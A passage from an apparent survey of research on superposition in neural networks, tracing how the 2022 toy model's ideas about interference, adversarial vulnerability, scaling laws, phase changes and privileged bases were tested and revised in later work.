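Much of this was already familiar in other fields. Engineers use "crosstalk" for a signal that leaks from one channel into another. Compressed sensing also requires directions that overlap little, and its results limit superposition. Recovering vectors of length n with k nonzero entries takes on the order of k log(n/k) dimensions. In the toy data k is roughly pn, where p is the density, so m dimensions can hold at most on the order of m/(p log(1/p)) features. By this bound, the number of usable features grows at most in proportion to m, even though the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially. Cutting the density from 10 percent to 1 percent raises the bound about fivefold.

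The toy network's task is harder than a compressed-sensing algorithm's, because the algorithm can search at length for the sparsest vector that fits the summary, while the network has only one multiplication and one ReLU. But the network can learn its own directions and ignore unimportant features.

Neuroscientists had studied a similar trade-off in codes that spread information over many neurons. For instance, four on-off neurons can encode sixteen coloured shapes if only one shape appears at a time. Elhage and colleagues treated the chance of two features occurring together as a central quantity, and noted that this was not the case in the neuroscience they knew.

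The toy network made the inherited idea of interference more specific in three ways. The usual measures of overlap in compressed sensing ignore its sign, but in the toy network the sign determines whether an overlap causes any error when one feature is active. The bias can remove small positive interference, but it also suppresses weak signals. The average error from an overlap depends on how often the two features are active together, as well as on the angle between them.

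Elhage and colleagues tested that last dependence by linking features so that they were always active together or never were. Features that never co-occurred came to point in opposite directions, where their interference is negative and harmless. Features that always co-occurred settled at right angles if there was room. In a network with 20 features in 10 dimensions, split into two linked sets of ten, the features within each set were nearly perpendicular, although the network as a whole was in superposition. Three linked pairs in two dimensions did not have enough room, so the partners lay side by side. At higher densities, the partners merged into one direction representing their sum, as in principal component analysis. No pair had merged at densities below about 5 percent, and all three had by about 25 percent.

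The basic idea was old, and a reader of the compressed-sensing literature could have derived some of this before 2022. The toy network made the idea more precise by supplying a formula that contains all three effects and a system in which anyone can measure them.

### Adversarial examples

Researchers soon used the concept outside interpretability, to explain adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail, such as a photograph of a truck with faint noise that makes a classifier label it a car. Superposition lets an attacker change the output for one feature by making tiny changes to every feature that overlaps with it, as well as to the feature itself. Without superposition, the attacker would have to change the feature itself. In the pentagon, the weights leading to one output are 1, 0.309, 0.309, −0.809 and −0.809. A change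 of total length 0.1, divided among the inputs in proportion to these weights, moves an active output by 0.158. Without overlaps, a change of that length could move the output by at most 0.1.

Elhage and colleagues tested this with attacks of up to a tenth of the average input's length. The standard way to find an attack is to follow the slope of the loss, but on very sparse inputs most of the ReLUs output zero, where the slope is also zero. They therefore calculated the best attack on each feature from WᵀW and kept the most damaging one. As superposition formed, vulnerability rose to more than three times that of a network without it, closely tracking the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, because there are good theories that do not involve it.

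Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the test with 100 features in 20 dimensions and found a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability and features per dimension. Sparsity changed along with superposition, so the correlation could have come from the data. To check this, they trained networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs, a standard defence. At the same density, these networks stored fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. They were often more robust than their level of superposition predicted. Against a stronger attack, ordinary networks also became less vulnerable when their features formed opposite pairs, which Gorton and Lewis could not explain. The last two findings suggest that vulnerability depends on which features overlap and how, as well as on how many there are.

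Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is less direct. Nobody can count that network's true features, so they used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders as a proxy for superposition. Adversarially trained versions of ResNet18 gave lower errors, which they read as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other cause, but the training might instead concentrate the activations in fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct however much the features overlap. A strong attack also raised the average number of active autoencoder features in the last stage from 126 to 351. This would be expected if attacks exploit many small overlaps, though a weaker attack hardly changed the number.

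A classifier's output layer allows a more direct measurement, because it has one known direction for each class. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, began with small linear networks that had to pick the class with the most evidence. They derived the best possible attack from the overlaps between classes, and the attacks found by a standard search pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the weights of a linear network determine the best attack whether or not the classes overlap. Stronger evidence comes from networks that had one dimension per class, where 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack.

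Stevinson and colleagues also studied why an attack designed for one network often works on another. Elhage and colleagues had suggested in 2022 that correlations in the data might push different networks towards the same arrangement of features. In the small networks, attacks transferred 5 percent of the time when the inputs were uncorrelated, 33 percent when they were correlated in pairs and 98 percent when a single pattern of correlation linked all the classes. The networks' arrangements of features also became more alike from the first of these conditions to the last.

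Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer before the output. For ten classes of image, the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Interference therefore explains much more about attacks on these networks when the layer is very narrow than when it is wider. Strong weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights, had a similar effect to narrowing the layer. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that a network can be vulnerable without it.

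### Interference and scaling laws

Larger language models reach lower losses, along a fairly regular curve known as a scaling law. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposed that interference accounts for part of this improvement. Liu and colleagues used the toy network with up to 10,240 features of unequal frequency and varied its width m. To control superposition separately from the data, they applied either weight decay or its reverse, which pushed the length of every feature's direction towards 1.

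When superposition was weak, most of the loss came from features that the network dropped, so it depended on how common those features were. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1), where m is the network's width. When superposition was strong, the network represented every feature and the loss came from overlaps between their directions. If many more than m directions share m dimensions, the largest overlap is at least about 1/√m, and its square at least about 1/m. The measured loss also fell as 1/m for many frequency distributions, though not for very uneven ones.

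Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token, a word or piece of a word, as a feature and took its direction from the model's output matrix. The mean squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on width fell as 1/m^0.91, with an uncertainty of 0.04 in the exponent. Published results for another family, Chinchilla, implied an exponent of 0.88.

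This work measured interference in larger models than any other work that followed the toy network. But the close match alone does not show that training arranged the tokens as it arranges features in the toy network, because directions chosen at random in m dimensions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m. Larger language models are also deeper, and Liu and colleagues had to assume that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, concludes that the measurements support one interpretation of the output matrix but do not identify what drives the loss in the network as a whole. It recommends testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature statistics change.

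According to a later theoretical paper, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), the loss falls inversely with width only above a critical width, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features. Below that width, increasing the width has little effect on the loss. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) extends the account from width to training time, again in a simplified model.

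The scaling work does not fit the thesis about concepts well. Liu and colleagues found that the ReLU and the bias do not affect how the loss scales, so their explanation depends only on squared overlaps, which the linear formula already contained, and does not use the distinction between positive and negative interference. They used the toy network as a simplified stand-in for a language model and compared its numbers with those from real language models. If their account is right, the toy network succeeded here mainly as a representation of a language model.

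### From features to weights

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) of Anthropic reinterpreted the grid WᵀW as a set of connections from input features to output features. The network's task is to copy each feature, so the connections on the diagonal are useful. The others exist because the features have to share dimensions. The same should happen between two layers of any network in superposition. Someone who identifies every feature correctly and then works out the connections between them will find many that serve no purpose, which the researchers call interference weights.

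Olah, Turner and Conerly defined interference weights in two ways that do not always agree. Under the first definition, an interference weight is the difference between an observed connection and the one that an ideal network without superposition would have. Under the second, it is a connection whose removal does not make the loss worse. They trained two networks, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random starting points. The useful connections were strong in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated toy network, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding small weights would not separate them. They presented this work with low confidence, as something to share at a lab meeting.

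A follow-up, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for such connections in a one-layer transformer trained on text. Its 2.9 million parameters expand into about 331 million connections among tokens, positions, features and outputs. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token. Since "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, this connection can only make the prediction worse. Removing the 70 percent of connections with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.1. But some harmful connections had large effects, and even the useful ones that remained appeared to outnumber the model's original parameters.

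This line of work measured interference in a real but tiny transformer. In the far larger Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic had found many connections between features that were never active together across millions of tokens. It suggested that these were interference weights but had no further evidence. The work also changed the concept of interference from an error on a particular input, as it was in 2022, to a property of a connection, which researchers can look for without running the network on an attack or a rare combination of features.

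### Interference that helps

The most serious revision is that interference can help produce the correct output. Suppose that two features are always active together and always have the same value x. A network can give both the same direction, each with a squared length of ½. The readout of each feature is then ½x from its own signal plus ½x of interference from the other, which adds up to the correct value, x. The squared lengths add up to 1, instead of the 2 needed to store the features separately.

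Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, showed that something similar happens with more realistic data. They kept the 2022 network but replaced its invented features with the 10,000 most frequent words in a large set of Wikipedia articles, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions. Each input recorded which of these words appeared in a passage. Unlike independent features, words are correlated, and a few broad patterns account for much of the correlation. The trained network used these correlations. "December" added to the readout of "Christmas", and the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order.

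Whether a network arranges features to support one another depends on how many dimensions it has. With 200 dimensions, words of similar meaning formed clear clusters. With 800, the clusters weakened, but weight decay restored them because this arrangement needs smaller weights. The ReLU still removed the remaining harmful interference.

Other researchers had found clusters of related features and a circle of months in real language models, and the original toy network's pentagons and opposite pairs explain neither. A network that only records which words occur is very different from a language model, so the structures may have different causes in the two. Elhage and colleagues had also seen a hint of the effect when correlated features settled side by side. But they treated interference as harmful throughout, and Prieto and colleagues showed that this follows from assuming nearly independent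 features. The formula for how much one feature leaks into another has not changed since 2022, but whether the leak counts as an error depends on the data.

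## Phase change: when a feature is stored, shared or dropped

In the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, a feature seemed to have three distinct outcomes. The network dropped it, stored it in a dimension shared with other features, or gave it a dimension to itself. The switches between these outcomes looked abrupt, even though the harm from interference grows smoothly as features become denser, and the benefit of storing a feature grows smoothly as it becomes more important. Elhage and colleagues called such a switch a phase change, a term from physics for events like the melting of ice. They said they meant it in the general sense of "discontinuous change". In the stricter physical sense, a discontinuity arises only in the limit of an infinitely large system.

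### Two features in one dimension

Changing the sparsity of a large network's data affects all its features at once, which makes it hard to see why any one of them switches between being stored, shared or dropped. Elhage and colleagues therefore studied the smallest possible case, two features and one dimension. They fixed the importance of the first feature at 1, and varied the importance I of the second from 0.1 to 10 and the density p of both from 1 down to 0.01. For every combination they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the others. They plotted the length of the second feature's direction and its overlap with the first feature's direction.

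The plot divides into three regions. The network stores only whichever feature is more important when the data is dense, and stores both as an opposite pair when the data is sparse. The closer the two features are in importance, the denser the data can be before the network stops storing both.

One can predict these boundaries by comparing the losses of three natural weight settings: W = [1, 0] drops the second feature, W = [0, 1] drops the first, and W = [1, −1] stores both.

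Suppose the network drops the second feature. The first comes through without error. For the second, the best the network can do is use the bias to output the feature's average value, p/2. The average squared error is then the variance of the feature, p/3 − p²/4, so the loss is

I(p/3 − p²/4)

Now suppose the network stores both as opposites, with no bias. Both outputs are right unless both features are active, which happens with probability p². In that case the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and each is wrong by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, so the loss is

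(1 + I)p²/6

Setting the two losses equal shows that, for I up to 1, sharing is better whenever

p < 4I/(2 + 5I)

When the two features are equally important (I = 1), the threshold is 4/7, or about 0.57. It falls to 0.16 at I = 0.1. If the second feature is more important than the first, the alternative to sharing is to drop the first, and the threshold becomes 4/(5 + 2I), which is also 0.16 at I = 10.

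| Density p (with I = 1) | Loss if one feature is dropped | Loss if both share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 4/7 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.213 |

At a density of 0.1, dropping a feature costs about nine times as much as sharing. At 0.8, it costs half as much.

Physicists classify phase transitions by the behaviour of the free energy, the quantity that a material minimises at a fixed temperature and pressure. Ice has a lower free energy than liquid water below 0 °C, and water has the lower free energy above it. Where the two curves cross, the minimum free energy is continuous but its slope, or first derivative, jumps, so the transition is called first-order. In the toy network, the loss takes the place of the free energy and density can take the place of temperature. As the density p rises through 4/7 with I = 1, the lowest loss is continuous at 0.109 but its slope drops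 from 0.38 to 0.05, and the best weights switch from [1, −1] to [1, 0] or [0, 1]. Elhage and colleagues called the change first-order because of this jump in slope.

*Toy Models of Superposition* repeats the experiment with three features in two dimensions. The network can share a dimension between the extra feature and one of the others, or pair the other two and give the extra feature its own dimension. Since the loss from a pair is proportional to the sum of the two features' importances, the two least important features should share. On sparse data, the extra feature should therefore move from a shared dimension to its own when it becomes more important than the others.

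### What an exact solution changed

Comparing a few fixed arrangements produces a kink wherever two of their loss curves cross. The kink does not show that a network jumps from one arrangement to the other, because weights in between might have a lower loss than both.

In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact expected loss of the two-feature network, without biases, for every pair of weights. He found an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues had missed. When the data are dense and both features are important, the best weights are both about 1/√2, so the two features lie in the same direction. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime.

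A short calculation for two equally important features shows why the model can merge them. When they are merged, each output is the average of the two inputs, and the loss is p/3 − p²/4. Dropping one feature gives a higher loss, p/3, if there is no bias to supply its average value. Storing the two as opposites gives a loss of p²/3. Merging is therefore better than dropping one feature at any density p, and better than storing them as opposites when p is above 4/7. Elhage and colleagues had seen only correlated features merge, and replied that they had not realised it could happen without correlation.

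The change between opposite and merged features appears to be discontinuous. Elsewhere, McGrath found that the best weights move smoothly as the sparsity changes, which explains a blurry patch where the three regions of the original plot meet. For example, when the second feature has importance 0.1 and density 0.18, again without biases, dropping it gives a loss of 0.00600 and storing it as a full-length opposite gives 0.00594. But W = [1, −0.5], which makes the second feature's direction half as long, gives a lower loss of 0.00578. The network can therefore bring the feature in gradually. The simpler calculation has a kink where the loss curves for dropping and storing the feature cross, because it leaves out the intermediate weights.

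Some edges of the phase diagram are therefore sharp and others are not. McGrath also noticed that, for some combinations of density and importance, the loss has two separate minima, and the better one can be much harder to reach through training. A trained network therefore does not always show which arrangement is best. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) gives an example from a new version of the experiment with 20 dimensions. At high sparsity, networks seemed to be using superposition even when they had a dimension for every feature. This happened because rare features had appeared in too few training batches. After 8,000 training steps instead of 1,500, every feature had its own dimension and the loss was close to zero.

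### Fractions of a dimension

Elhage and colleagues next studied how features share dimensions, using 400 features of equal importance and density in 30 dimensions. They estimated the number of stored features by adding up the squared lengths of all the feature directions, then divided 30 by this estimate to get the number of dimensions per feature. As the data became sparser, this number fell unevenly from 1, staying near 1/2 over a wide range where the network stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

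To measure the room that each feature gets, they defined its dimensionality:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is the direction Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. The numerator measures how fully the network stores the feature. The denominator sums the squared projections of every feature, including feature i itself, onto that direction. A feature with a dimension to itself has D = 1, and a dropped feature has D = 0. In an opposite pair, each feature has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In an equilateral triangle, the other two directions each have a dot product of −1/2 with the first, so D = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

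When they plotted this number for every feature, most of the points clustered at a few simple fractions.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | D of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (two parallel squares, one twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The network splits its 30 dimensions into small groups at right angles to one another, so features in different groups do not interfere. Within each group, D is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features that share them. For instance, when five features occupy three dimensions, three of them form a triangle with D = 2/3 and the other two form an opposite pair along the remaining axis with D = 1/2, rather than all five having D = 3/5.

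Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons on a sphere arrange themselves to minimise their energy. If every stored feature has length 1 and there are no biases, minimising interference on very sparse data is also a problem of spreading points over a sphere, though with an unusual energy function.

In *Spectral Superposition* (2026), Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues explained the fractions with the matrix WWᵀ. They proved that when the features use up all the available dimensions, each feature lies within one eigenspace of this matrix, a set of directions that the matrix stretches by the same factor. Features in different eigenspaces cannot interfere. For features of length 1, D is the reciprocal of the stretching factor. The factor is 3/2 for a triangle and 2 for an opposite pair, so D is 2/3 and 1/2 respectively. This explanation covers all the shapes from 2022.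 The same analysis applies to any weight matrix, so researchers can use it to check whether features in other networks fall into separate groups.

On the two-feature plot, sharing is a single phase between dropping a feature and giving it its own dimension. The clusters complicate this idea of a phase change because they show that the larger networks have many ways of sharing, which Elhage and colleagues compared loosely to the several crystal forms of ice.

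Elhage and colleagues also varied how common one feature was in a network with five features in two dimensions. At a density of 0.05, the five directions form a regular pentagon when all the features are equally common. As one feature became more common, the other four directions moved away from it, and as it became rarer, they moved closer. These changes were gradual until the feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, when the best arrangement became two opposite pairs, with the rare feature dropped. Because training often left a network in the worse arrangement, they could plot the loss of both arrangements on each side of the switch and see the curves cross. This is better evidence for a first-order change than the two-feature calculation, since the curves come from trained networks whose weights were free to adjust.

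Elhage and colleagues had doubts about whether the geometry would carry over to real networks, partly because it seemed to them in some ways "too elegant to be true". The regular shapes also depend on features being equally common, equally important and independent.

### A budget of dimensions

In another comment published with the paper, Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that the phase diagrams looked quite different when Redwood replaced the ReLU with other activation functions. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) then gave a more general account of where the boundaries come from.

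"Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks" treats dimensionality, which it calls capacity, as a limited total divided among features. Each feature can have between 0 and 1, and the total cannot exceed the number of dimensions. At the lowest loss, a little extra capacity must reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that has only part of a dimension, since otherwise the network could do better by moving capacity from one to another. A feature gets a full dimension if extra capacity reduces the loss by more than this shared amount right up to the limit of 1. It gets nothing if even the first small amount of capacity reduces the loss by less.

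Whether features share capacity depends on how its value changes as a feature gets more of it. If each addition is worth less than the last, as tends to happen with sparse data, it is best to spread capacity out. Dense data tend to produce increasing returns, and then it is best to give each feature all or nothing. This explains why a feature's dimensionality so often sits at exactly 0 or 1 even when its importance varies smoothly.

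Scherlis and colleagues solved one case completely. Their network has to calculate a weighted sum of the squares of its inputs, using fewer squaring neurons than inputs, rather than store features and read them back. They measured sparsity by kurtosis (k), a statistic that is high when a quantity is usually near zero but occasionally large. If each input is active with probability p and uniformly distributed around zero when active, k is 1.8/p.

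In a model with six features and three neurons, where five of the features are equally important, the sixth feature's capacity depends on its importance and on the features' density. At k = 3 (a density of 0.6), its capacity jumps from zero to a full dimension when it becomes more important than the others. At k = 13 (a density of about 0.14), its capacity stays at zero until it is a quarter as important as each of the others, then rises steadily, reaching half a dimension when all six are equally important and a full dimension when the sixth is twice as important as each of the others.

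On dense data, the diagram has a line of sudden changes that ends at a critical point, beyond which the changes are gradual. Scherlis and colleagues compared this with physical systems that have such a point. Water, for example, boils abruptly at ordinary pressures but passes smoothly from liquid to gas above a critical pressure. They noted that the comparison fails at both edges of the shared region, where the value of extra capacity in their network has kinks but a typical physical system would change smoothly. They could not tell whether the network has any counterpart to critical exponents, the numbers that describe how a material behaves close to its critical point.

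The same paper gives context for Redwood's comment about activation functions. Scherlis and colleagues drew the diagrams for squaring, the ReLU and GeLU, a smoothed ReLU. For their own network, all three produced the same general shape. The two kinds of network differed more. In the 2022 network, features stayed near D = 1/2 over a large region, as expected from opposite pairs, whereas in Redwood's network capacity changed steadily from 0 to 1. This happened because Redwood's features shared their dimensions in one large group instead of many small ones.

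They also proved that a single large group can divide its dimensions among the features in any proportion. Features that use all the available room therefore produce simple fractions only if they also form small groups and have equal shares within each group. Whether they do depends on the task and the data.

### Jumps during training

Everything so far concerns which arrangement is best for given data, but Elhage and colleagues used similar language for changes during training. They tracked the dimensionality of each feature in a network with many identical features that all ended up in opposite pairs. Some features jumped from one value to another and swapped places with others, and the loss fell suddenly when they did. Elhage and colleagues compared these jumps to changes of energy level in an atom, and suspected that the smooth loss curves of large networks are made up of many such jumps,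 each too small to notice. McGrath suggested that the jumps occur when the weights move from one minimum of the loss to another.

The two kinds of sudden change are easy to confuse. The phase diagram shows how finished networks differ when the researcher changes the data, while the jumps during training happen as a network's weights change and the data stay the same. A network can go through several jumps in training and still end up with an arrangement far from any boundary in the phase diagram.

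Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, sought a more precise meaning for the jumps. They studied very sparse data, with exactly one active feature in each input, and mostly used six features in two dimensions. They proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, where the loss has zero slope and training can therefore slow almost to a halt.

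They then brought in Bayesian statistics, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and updates these probabilities as data arrive. For a given region of weights, the quantity to minimise is roughly

F = nL + λ log n

In this formula n is the number of data points (elsewhere in this account it is the number of features), L is the loss at the best point in the region and λ measures complexity. For the simpler polygons, λ is half the number of parameters that the data determine. Because n grows faster than log n, a complex arrangement with a lower loss becomes more probable than a simple one with a higher loss once the dataset is large enough. A pentagon that leaves out the sixth feature has a loss of 0.069 and λ = 7. A hexagon has a loss of 0.048 and λ = 8.5. Its λ is higher because the data also determine the sixth feature's two weights and its bias. The theory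 predicted that the hexagon would become more probable than the pentagon at about 600 data points. When Chen and colleagues sampled from the actual probabilities, this happened between 600 and 700.

The Bayesian transition has a clear mathematical definition, but it happens as the dataset grows, not as training proceeds. In ordinary training, Chen and colleagues found that the loss stayed flat for long stretches at the values of the known polygons, with sudden drops in between, and that their estimate of complexity rose at each drop. They proposed that a Bayesian transition between the same two arrangements underlies every such drop.

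The evidence for this is suggestive. Their analysis supported it for most of the jumps they observed and was inconclusive for two. Not every Bayesian transition has a matching jump in training, since they never saw training go from the pentagon to the hexagon, the clearest Bayesian transition. They also started many of the runs close to a four-sided arrangement to make jumps easier to observe, so the runs are weak evidence of how often jumps occur from ordinary starting points.

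### Larger networks and divided ones

Physicists usually reserve "phase transition" for systems with very many parts, and the two-feature network has only a few. *Emergent phases of superposition* comes closest to the physical meaning. It used the 2022 network with 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, of which 50 were active on average, and found that loss falls inversely with width only above a critical width.

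Narrow networks stored some features, with directions of substantial length, and gave the rest directions of almost no length, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. As the width increased, the networks stored more features, until they stored all of them. The paper uses the stored fraction as an order parameter, the physicists' term for a quantity that shows which phase a system is in. This fraction reaches 1 smoothly, so the transition is continuous. The transition becomes strictly sharp only when the width and the numbers of active and total features are all very large.

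The cause is again a balance between two costs. Dropping a feature costs the same however wide the network is, while the interference from storing it shrinks as the width grows. The critical width is roughly proportional to

E log(n/E)

where n is again the number of features and E is the average number active at once. Doubling E from 50 to 100 among 10,000 features raises the critical width by a factor of about 1.7.

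The formula has the same form as the compressed-sensing limit, k log(n/k). Researchers in that field had long known of a phase transition at such a limit, where recovery of the sparse vector almost always succeeds on one side and almost always fails on the other. Elhage and colleagues noticed the parallel in 2022 and called it "suspicious", but could not connect the recovery of a whole vector to what happens to a single feature. The later result connects the two, because the width at which recovery becomes possible is also, up to a constant factor, the width at which storing every feature becomes worthwhile.

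Even narrow networks in this study stored more features than they had dimensions. The boundary therefore separates networks that store some features from networks that store all of them, and networks on both sides use superposition. When features are sparse, independent and equally important, avoiding superposition is never the best choice. The gain from storing one extra feature is proportional to p, while the penalty for pairing it with another feature is proportional to p², which is much smaller.

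There is some evidence of the same boundary outside toy networks. *Emergent phases of superposition* cites a study by Sarkar and Deka of small networks trained to imitate a language model. When these networks were narrower than a critical width of the same form, their loss levelled off at a floor, which Sarkar and Deka attribute to dropped features. A floor could have other causes, so this is weaker evidence than seeing the features disappear.

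The boundaries are less sharp in some other networks. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) repeated the phase-diagram experiments with a mixture of experts, a design used in many language models, in which a router sends each input to a few of several subnetworks. With one subnetwork, they found the same abrupt changes as in 2022. With two or more, most of the changes became gradual, and the subnetworks tended to use less superposition. Between about 48 and 70 percent sparsity, the diagrams for some of these networks were a patchwork, with different outcomes at neighbouring points. Chaudhari and colleagues took this to mean that several arrangements have almost the same loss in that range.

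These networks had only two or three features, so they show that abrupt changes are not inevitable but are weak evidence about how large mixtures of experts behave. They also had more total capacity than the single networks in the comparison, which held constant only the part of the network active on each input. The extra capacity may explain some of the smoothing.

### Physics, analogy or classification

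The term "phase change" has come to cover several different things. It can be literally correct when applied to a trained network's best arrangement. The loss curves of the pentagon and the two opposite pairs cross, and the lowest loss has a kink at the crossing, which is what defines a first-order transition. Such a kink does not need a large system, and the lowest energy state of a small physical system at zero temperature can switch in the same way. But the small network lacks the collective behaviour that makes phase transitions interesting to physicists, in which very many parts that each change smoothly produce a sudden change together.

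The physical meaning of "phase change" fits best in the large networks of 2026, which do have collective behaviour. But the transition in these networks is continuous, so it falls outside the 2022 definition by Elhage and colleagues, which required a discontinuous change and set aside the limit of infinite size. A researcher who reports a "phase change in superposition" could mean either, and the two meanings imply different behaviour near the boundary. For jumps during training, the term is still mostly an analogy, although Chen and colleagues have shown what a stricter version might look like.

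The classification of features as stored, shared or dropped has lasted better than the claim that the changes between these outcomes are sharp. Before 2022, researchers asked whether a neuron had one meaning or several. With the phase diagram, they could ask instead whether the network drops a feature, makes it share a dimension or gives it one of its own, and say which properties of the data decide the outcome. Dimensionality placed the three outcomes on a scale. Later researchers disagreed about how abrupt the changes are, but they mostly described them in these terms. Scherlis and colleagues used the dimensionality measure under another name, Chaudhari and colleagues calculated it for each subnetwork, and Ivanov and colleagues rewrote it in terms of eigenspaces.

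This supports the thesis that the toy network's main contribution was conceptual, with two reservations. First, compressed sensing already had phase diagrams, so the new part was applying one to individual features and to what a network learns. Second, calculating a feature's dimensionality requires knowing the directions of all the features that overlap with it. In the toy network these are the columns of W, but in a language model researchers have to estimate them, and missing any of them makes the calculated dimensionality too high.

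## Privileged basis: when single neurons can have a meaning

Olah and colleagues interpreted InceptionV1 one neuron at a time. The same approach fails on the basic toy network, even though the coordinates of its hidden layer look like neurons. It fails regardless of how many features the network stores. Elhage and colleagues explained why with a short argument about rotation.

### Rotating the hidden axes

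Let O be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a space without changing any length or angle. Its transpose Oᵀ undoes it, so OᵀO is the identity matrix. The toy network's output depends on its weights W only through WᵀW and the bias. If OW replaces W, then

(OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀOᵀOW = WᵀW

so the output is the same as before on every input, and so is the loss.

Suppose a network stores two features in two dimensions, with feature 1 on the first hidden axis and feature 2 on the second. Each hidden neuron is then monosemantic. If we rotate the feature directions by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, with weights of about 0.71 in size, so both neurons are polysemantic. The rotated network computes the same function as the original and is another example of polysemantic neurons without superposition. For this reason, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* defines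 superposition by the overlap between feature directions and by how well a decoder can read the features back, without mentioning neurons.

A layer whose axes are interchangeable in this way has no privileged basis. Word embeddings are another example, because multiplying every embedding by an invertible matrix M and the weights applied to them by M⁻¹ would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The embedding space can still contain meaningful directions, such as one for gender, but researchers have no reason to expect them to line up with the axes.

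### What a ReLU in the hidden layer changes

To give the axes a meaning, Elhage and colleagues added a second ReLU:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The new ReLU acts on each hidden coordinate separately, so its effect depends on where the axes are. In the example with two features, the rotation gives feature 2 the direction (−0.71, 0.71). When only feature 2 is active, with value 1, the ReLU turns (−0.71, 0.71) into (0, 0.71). Without a bias, the network then outputs 0.5 for both features, while the unrotated network outputs the correct values, 0 and 1.

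The example also shows why features tend to line up with neurons. A direction with no negative weights passes through the ReLU unchanged, but two such directions can be at right angles only if they share no neurons. A network can therefore store as many features as it has neurons, unchanged and without interference, by giving each feature its own neuron. When there are more features than neurons, they cannot all have their own, and superposition moves their directions away from the axes. A privileged basis makes it reasonable to ask what a neuron means but does not guarantee a simple answer. Elhage and colleagues call a representation basis-aligned if every feature lies along a single axis, and partially basis-aligned if every feature uses only a few axes.

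Elhage and colleagues tested this with 10 features and 5 neurons, making each feature three quarters as important as the one before. Networks this small were hard to train well, so they trained 1,000 for each sparsity level and kept the one with the lowest loss. On dense data, every neuron in the best network was monosemantic. As the data became sparser, polysemantic neurons appeared beside monosemantic ones and eventually replaced them. Even then, the arrangement was orderly, with each feature typically assigned to a particular set of neurons. They thought the switch looked like a phase change at the level of neurons, but did not see how to make that precise. Typical runs often ended in arrangements similar to the best one.

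The experiment has a larger weakness, which Elhage and colleagues called "a significant mark against studying this toy model". The network only has to copy its input, and the hidden ReLU doesn't help with that. If the hidden layer has biases, training makes them all positive, which keeps the neurons above zero, where a ReLU changes nothing. Without biases, a network with enough features produces a similar offset by averaging over many of them. Once every neuron stays above zero, the layer is linear and the rotation argument applies again. A ReLU in the architecture therefore makes the axes special only if the network's activations reach the point where the function bends.

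### Computing absolute values

Elhage and colleagues dealt with this by choosing a task that requires the ReLU. Feature values now range from −1 to 1, and the network has to output the absolute value of each. ReLU neurons can do this exactly, because

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

but it takes two neurons per feature, one for each sign. The weights into and out of the hidden layer are separate in this version:

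h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

With three features and six neurons, training found the textbook solution, which uses two neurons per feature. With 100 features and 40 neurons, that solution can handle only 20 features. Each neuron still represented a single feature when the data was dense, but when it was sparse, features shared neurons and the networks represented more features than they had neurons. Earlier experiments only stored features this way, whereas here the network also has to apply a nonlinear function to each one, which researchers call computation in superposition.

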